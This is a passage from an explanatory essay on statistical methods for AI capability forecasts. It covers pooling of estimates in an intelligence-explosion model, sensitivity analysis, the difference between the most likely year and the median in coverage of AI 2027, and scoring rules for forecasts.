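| Training computation for a fixed performance in recognising images | 0.92 | 1/6 | 0.47 |
| Improvements in language models that help equally at any scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.29 (borrowed) |

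Tadepalli gave the most weight to the running cost because his model concerns the computation that runs AI researchers. The weighted average of the rates is 0.92. To represent the uncertainty, he drew the rate from a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.40, the weighted average of the four spreads.

The average spread shows how unsure each source is of its own figure, but not how much the sources disagree. The disagreement is the weighted standard deviation of the logarithms of the rates:

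$$\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(\ln g_j - m)^2} = 0.93, \qquad m = \sum_j w_j \ln g_j$$

Here $g_j$ is each source's rate and $w_j$ is its weight. The disagreement alone is more than twice the spread that Tadepalli used, and both kinds of uncertainty together give a spread of about 1.02.

Tadepalli does give a reason for his method. He calls it linear pooling and compares it with log-linear pooling, which gives extra weight to sources with narrow intervals. The lowest estimate came without an interval, so he borrowed one from another source, and he didn't want that borrowed precision to affect the weights. This is a good reason to reject log-linear pooling, but it doesn't justify leaving out the disagreement. Statisticians normally use "linear pool" for a mixture, in which each run picks a source and then draws a rate from that source's distribution:

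```
repeat 10,000 times:
    source = one of the four, with chances 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6
    rate   = typical[source] * exp(spread[source] * standard_normal())
```

A mixture distribution keeps both Tadepalli's weights and the disagreement among his four sources. His formula would give a spread of 0.40 whether the sources agreed perfectly or differed by a factor of a hundred. With that spread, a rate of 0.09 or lower comes up less than once in 100 million draws, even though he gave the source that reported 0.09 a weight of one in six.

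His main result hardly changes, however. Efficiency grows fast enough for a software-driven intelligence explosion in 56% of his draws and in about 57% with the mixture, because the threshold is near the middle of both distributions. The mixture mainly changes the tails. It raises the chance of an efficiency ratio below 0.45, less than half of what an explosion requires, from 2.5% to about 18%.

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the lowest estimate. The disagreement between the other three is only 0.10, so the main question is whether the lowest one measures the right thing. It covers a gain of about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, out of a total of 6,930-fold, and leaves out improvements that help more as models get larger. A forecaster who thinks those improvements should count would drop the estimate, which raises the share of draws in which efficiency grows fast enough from 57%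 to about 69%. Readers learn more from seeing both percentages, with the reason for the difference, than from seeing either alone.

### Separating ignorance from chance

The EPA distinguishes uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, from variability, which is real differences between people, places or times. Further study can sometimes reduce uncertainty, but it can only describe variability more accurately. A two-layer simulation separates the two by sampling the unknown quantities in an outer loop and the varying ones in an inner loop.

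In the earlier example, a horizon of 10 hours, with a doubling time of probably around 6 months, had a 24% chance of passing 320 hours within two years. Suppose that individual models also land above or below the trend by luck, typically by half a doubling:

```
repeat 1,000 times:                      # what nobody knows
    D     = 6 * exp(0.316 * standard_normal())
    trend = log2(10) + 24 / D
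    hits  = 0
    repeat 1,000 times:                  # luck of a single model
        if trend + 0.5 * standard_normal() > log2(320):
            hits = hits + 1
    store hits / 1000
```

The program stores 1,000 probabilities, which average about a quarter, though few are close to a quarter. The chance of passing 320 hours is 2% if the doubling time is 6 months and 98% if it is 4 months, so a better measurement of the doubling time would nearly settle the question. If forecasters already knew that the doubling time was a little over 5 months, the chance would also be about a quarter, but the uncertainty would come entirely from luck, and no measurement could improve the forecast.

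The inner loop can also include differences between jobs. Suppose that by 2030 AI will meet all the requirements of either 20% or 60% of occupations, with equal probability. A single-layer simulation that draws a random occupation in each run would give 40%. It would give the same result if AI were certain to meet all the requirements of 40% of occupations, which would be much easier to plan for.

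For a question such as when AI will reach level 5 in language, nearly all the uncertainty comes from ignorance, so a second layer adds little.

### Finding the input that matters most

Sensitivity analysis shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. The simplest case is a date *T* that equals a number of doublings *n* times a doubling time *D*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

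$$\ln T = \ln n + \ln D$$

If the two inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add. For example, if the logarithm of *n* has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the logarithm of *D* has a standard deviation of 0.3, the variances are 0.01 and 0.09. The doubling time then accounts for 90% of the total variance, even though the standard deviation of its logarithm is only three times as large.

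The median is 43 months, and the 80% interval is 29 to 65 months. Knowing the exact number of doublings would narrow the interval only to 29 to 64 months, while knowing the exact doubling time would narrow it to 38 to 49. A forecaster with time to improve only one input should therefore work on the doubling time.

Variances don't simply add up in most models. Tadepalli therefore uses Sobol indices, which measure the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned one input exactly:

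$$S_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x_i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

*Y* is 1 in a run with an intelligence explosion and 0 otherwise, and $x_i$ is the input. The shares given earlier, 45% for efficiency growth and 24% for all the other inputs together, are indices of this kind. The index for the growth of research staff alone is 0.11. The 45% and 24% shares leave 31% of the variance, which would disappear only if someone learned both efficiency growth and the other inputs. For example, efficiency growth of 0.9 a year is enough for an intelligence explosion if research staff grow at 0.8, but not if they grow at 1.0.

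A low index means only that the input matters little within this model and over the range the forecaster chose. Tadepalli's index for how well some research tasks can substitute for others is 0.02. He says no direct estimate of this exists, and his range stops at 0.83. At 1 or above, his condition for capability would hold automatically. Computation for experiments may matter more than any of his inputs, but it has no index because it isn't in the model.

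The EPA therefore also uses "sensitivity" more broadly to mean how conclusions change when the model or the data change. Forecasters can treat the choice of formula as an input too. In the weighted software example, the formula accounts for about 63% of the variance in the logarithm of the arrival date, and the doubling time accounts for the other 37%. In a sensitivity analysis of the constant-doubling formula alone, the doubling time would have accounted for all of the variance.

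### The most likely year and the median

Even a well-built simulation can mislead readers who don't know whether the date it reports is the most likely year or the median. The most likely year is the one in which the most runs reach the milestone. The median is the date by which half of them have reached it. When a few runs take very long, the median is later than the most likely year.

For a lognormal distribution with spread *s*, the most likely time is the median multiplied by $e^{-s^2}$. Suppose a forecast from April 2025 has a median of 5 years and a spread of 0.8. The median date is April 2030, but the most likely time is 2.6 years after the forecast, in late 2027. Only 21% of runs reach the milestone by then, and only 14% reach it in the twelve months around that date.

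*AI 2027* caused this confusion. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published it and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Two months later, several newspapers reported that the group had changed its mind. In *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, for example, the Irish Examiner said that Kokotajlo had rolled back his timeline.

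AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects errors in news coverage of the group's forecasts. Several newspapers had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new date of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything had moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 makes the delay look about a year longer. Some reports also presented the default forecast on the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's inputs.

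The group was partly responsible. It admits it did not report its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default.

The newspapers' new date was a third kind of figure, the result of one run with every input at its median. This can differ from the median of all the runs. Tadepalli's model implies an explosion only if both ratios exceed 1. The lower ratio is 1.07 with his central inputs, but its median across the draws is 0.99. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report either that the central estimate implies an explosion or that the median estimate doesn't. The EPA asks analysts to show where the single-run result falls within the distribution and to explain any large difference.

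Readers also need to know what a forecast assumes. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be no slowdown. The group now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown can differ considerably from one that accounts for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 20% chance if companies or governments do. If there is a 25% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. A reader given only the 60% would have to guess how likely a slowdown was to estimate the overall probability.

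### Words with fixed meanings

Many readers remember a word better than a percentage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) therefore gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "virtually certain" at least 99%, and "unlikely" at most 33%.

The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence, from very low to very high, which depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. This is useful for AI forecasts because a doubtful model can produce a precise probability. In the software example, the horizon reaches the target by the end of 2030 in 92% of runs with a constant doubling time, which would be "very likely". With all three formulas, it does so in 73% of runs, or "likely". A careful report would add "low confidence", since nobody has good evidence for how to weight the formulas.

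### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecaster who expects someone to score the forecast has a reason to state the uncertainty honestly. Checking whether the result fell inside the 80% interval is not enough, because a forecaster could make the interval enormous. The interval score deals with this by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. For an 80% interval from *l* to *u* and a result *y*, it is

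$$(u-l) + 10\max(l-y,\,0) + 10\max(y-u,\,0)$$

and lower is better. With a penalty of 10 for each month outside the interval, forecasters get the best score on average by giving their true 10th and 90th percentiles.

The table gives scores for three forecasts of when software reaches the target. The narrowest uses only the measured error in the doubling time, the middle one uses a spread of 0.3, and the widest combines the three formulas.

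| 80% interval, months | Result at 24 months | At 43 months | At 80 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to 49 | 151 | 11 | 321 |
| 29 to 64 | 85 | 35 | 195 |
| 28 to 103 | 115 | 75 | 75 |

The narrow forecast scores best if the result is near the middle and very badly otherwise. If AI reaches the target after 24 months, the widest forecast scores worse than the medium-width one, because nearly all of its extra width covers slower progress. Widening an interval improves the score only if the extra width is on the side where the result falls.

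Unlike the interval score, which uses only two percentiles, the continuous ranked probability score uses the whole distribution. It is the average distance between the runs and the result, minus half the average distance between two randomly chosen runs. Without the subtraction, forecasters would do best by reporting only their median. If a forecast is a single date, the score is the error in months, so a distribution and a single best guess can be compared on the same scale.

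Forecasts for the 2030s also need to include predictions for earlier years that can be scored. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first year of their scenario with reality and concluded that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as they had described. When they counted every prediction separately instead of grouping them by category, the average was 75% and the median 84%. In August the group dropped some old predictions and put the pace at roughly 70–90%. These decisions may be reasonable, but fixing the scoring method in advance would have prevented any suspicion that the forecasters chose it to suit the result.

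### What a report should contain

The EPA's standard is that an outsider should be able to reproduce the analysis. For a simulation of AI ability levels, that requires at least the following:

- The distribution and source of every input, including the starting levels and cut-points. Burmaster and Anderson (1994), in *Principles of Good Practice for the Use of Monte Carlo Techniques*, wanted analysts to distinguish assumptions from data explicitly. Forecasters should also say whether they saw any results before they chose the inputs, as Lifland did in August for his inputs on coding uplift.
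- The correlations between inputs. If nobody has measured them, the report should give results for several plausible values. Tadepalli draws his inputs independently because he considers their sources unrelated, but two of them come from the same set of METR tasks.
- The form of the model, with all formulas, the code and the random seed. The report should name important causes that the model leaves out and give the results of at least one rival model.
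- The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each ability, and the joint probabilities for combinations that matter. The report should label any most likely year as such and state the share of runs in which AI never reaches the level.
- The conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown, no major war, or the release of the best models to the public. If possible, the report should also estimate how likely these conditions are to hold.
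- The changes since the last version, with the separate effect of each. Running the old model on the new data shows how much of a shift came from evidence and how much from remodelling.
- A date for scoring, preferably within a year, with the exact question, the source that will settle it and the scoring rule.
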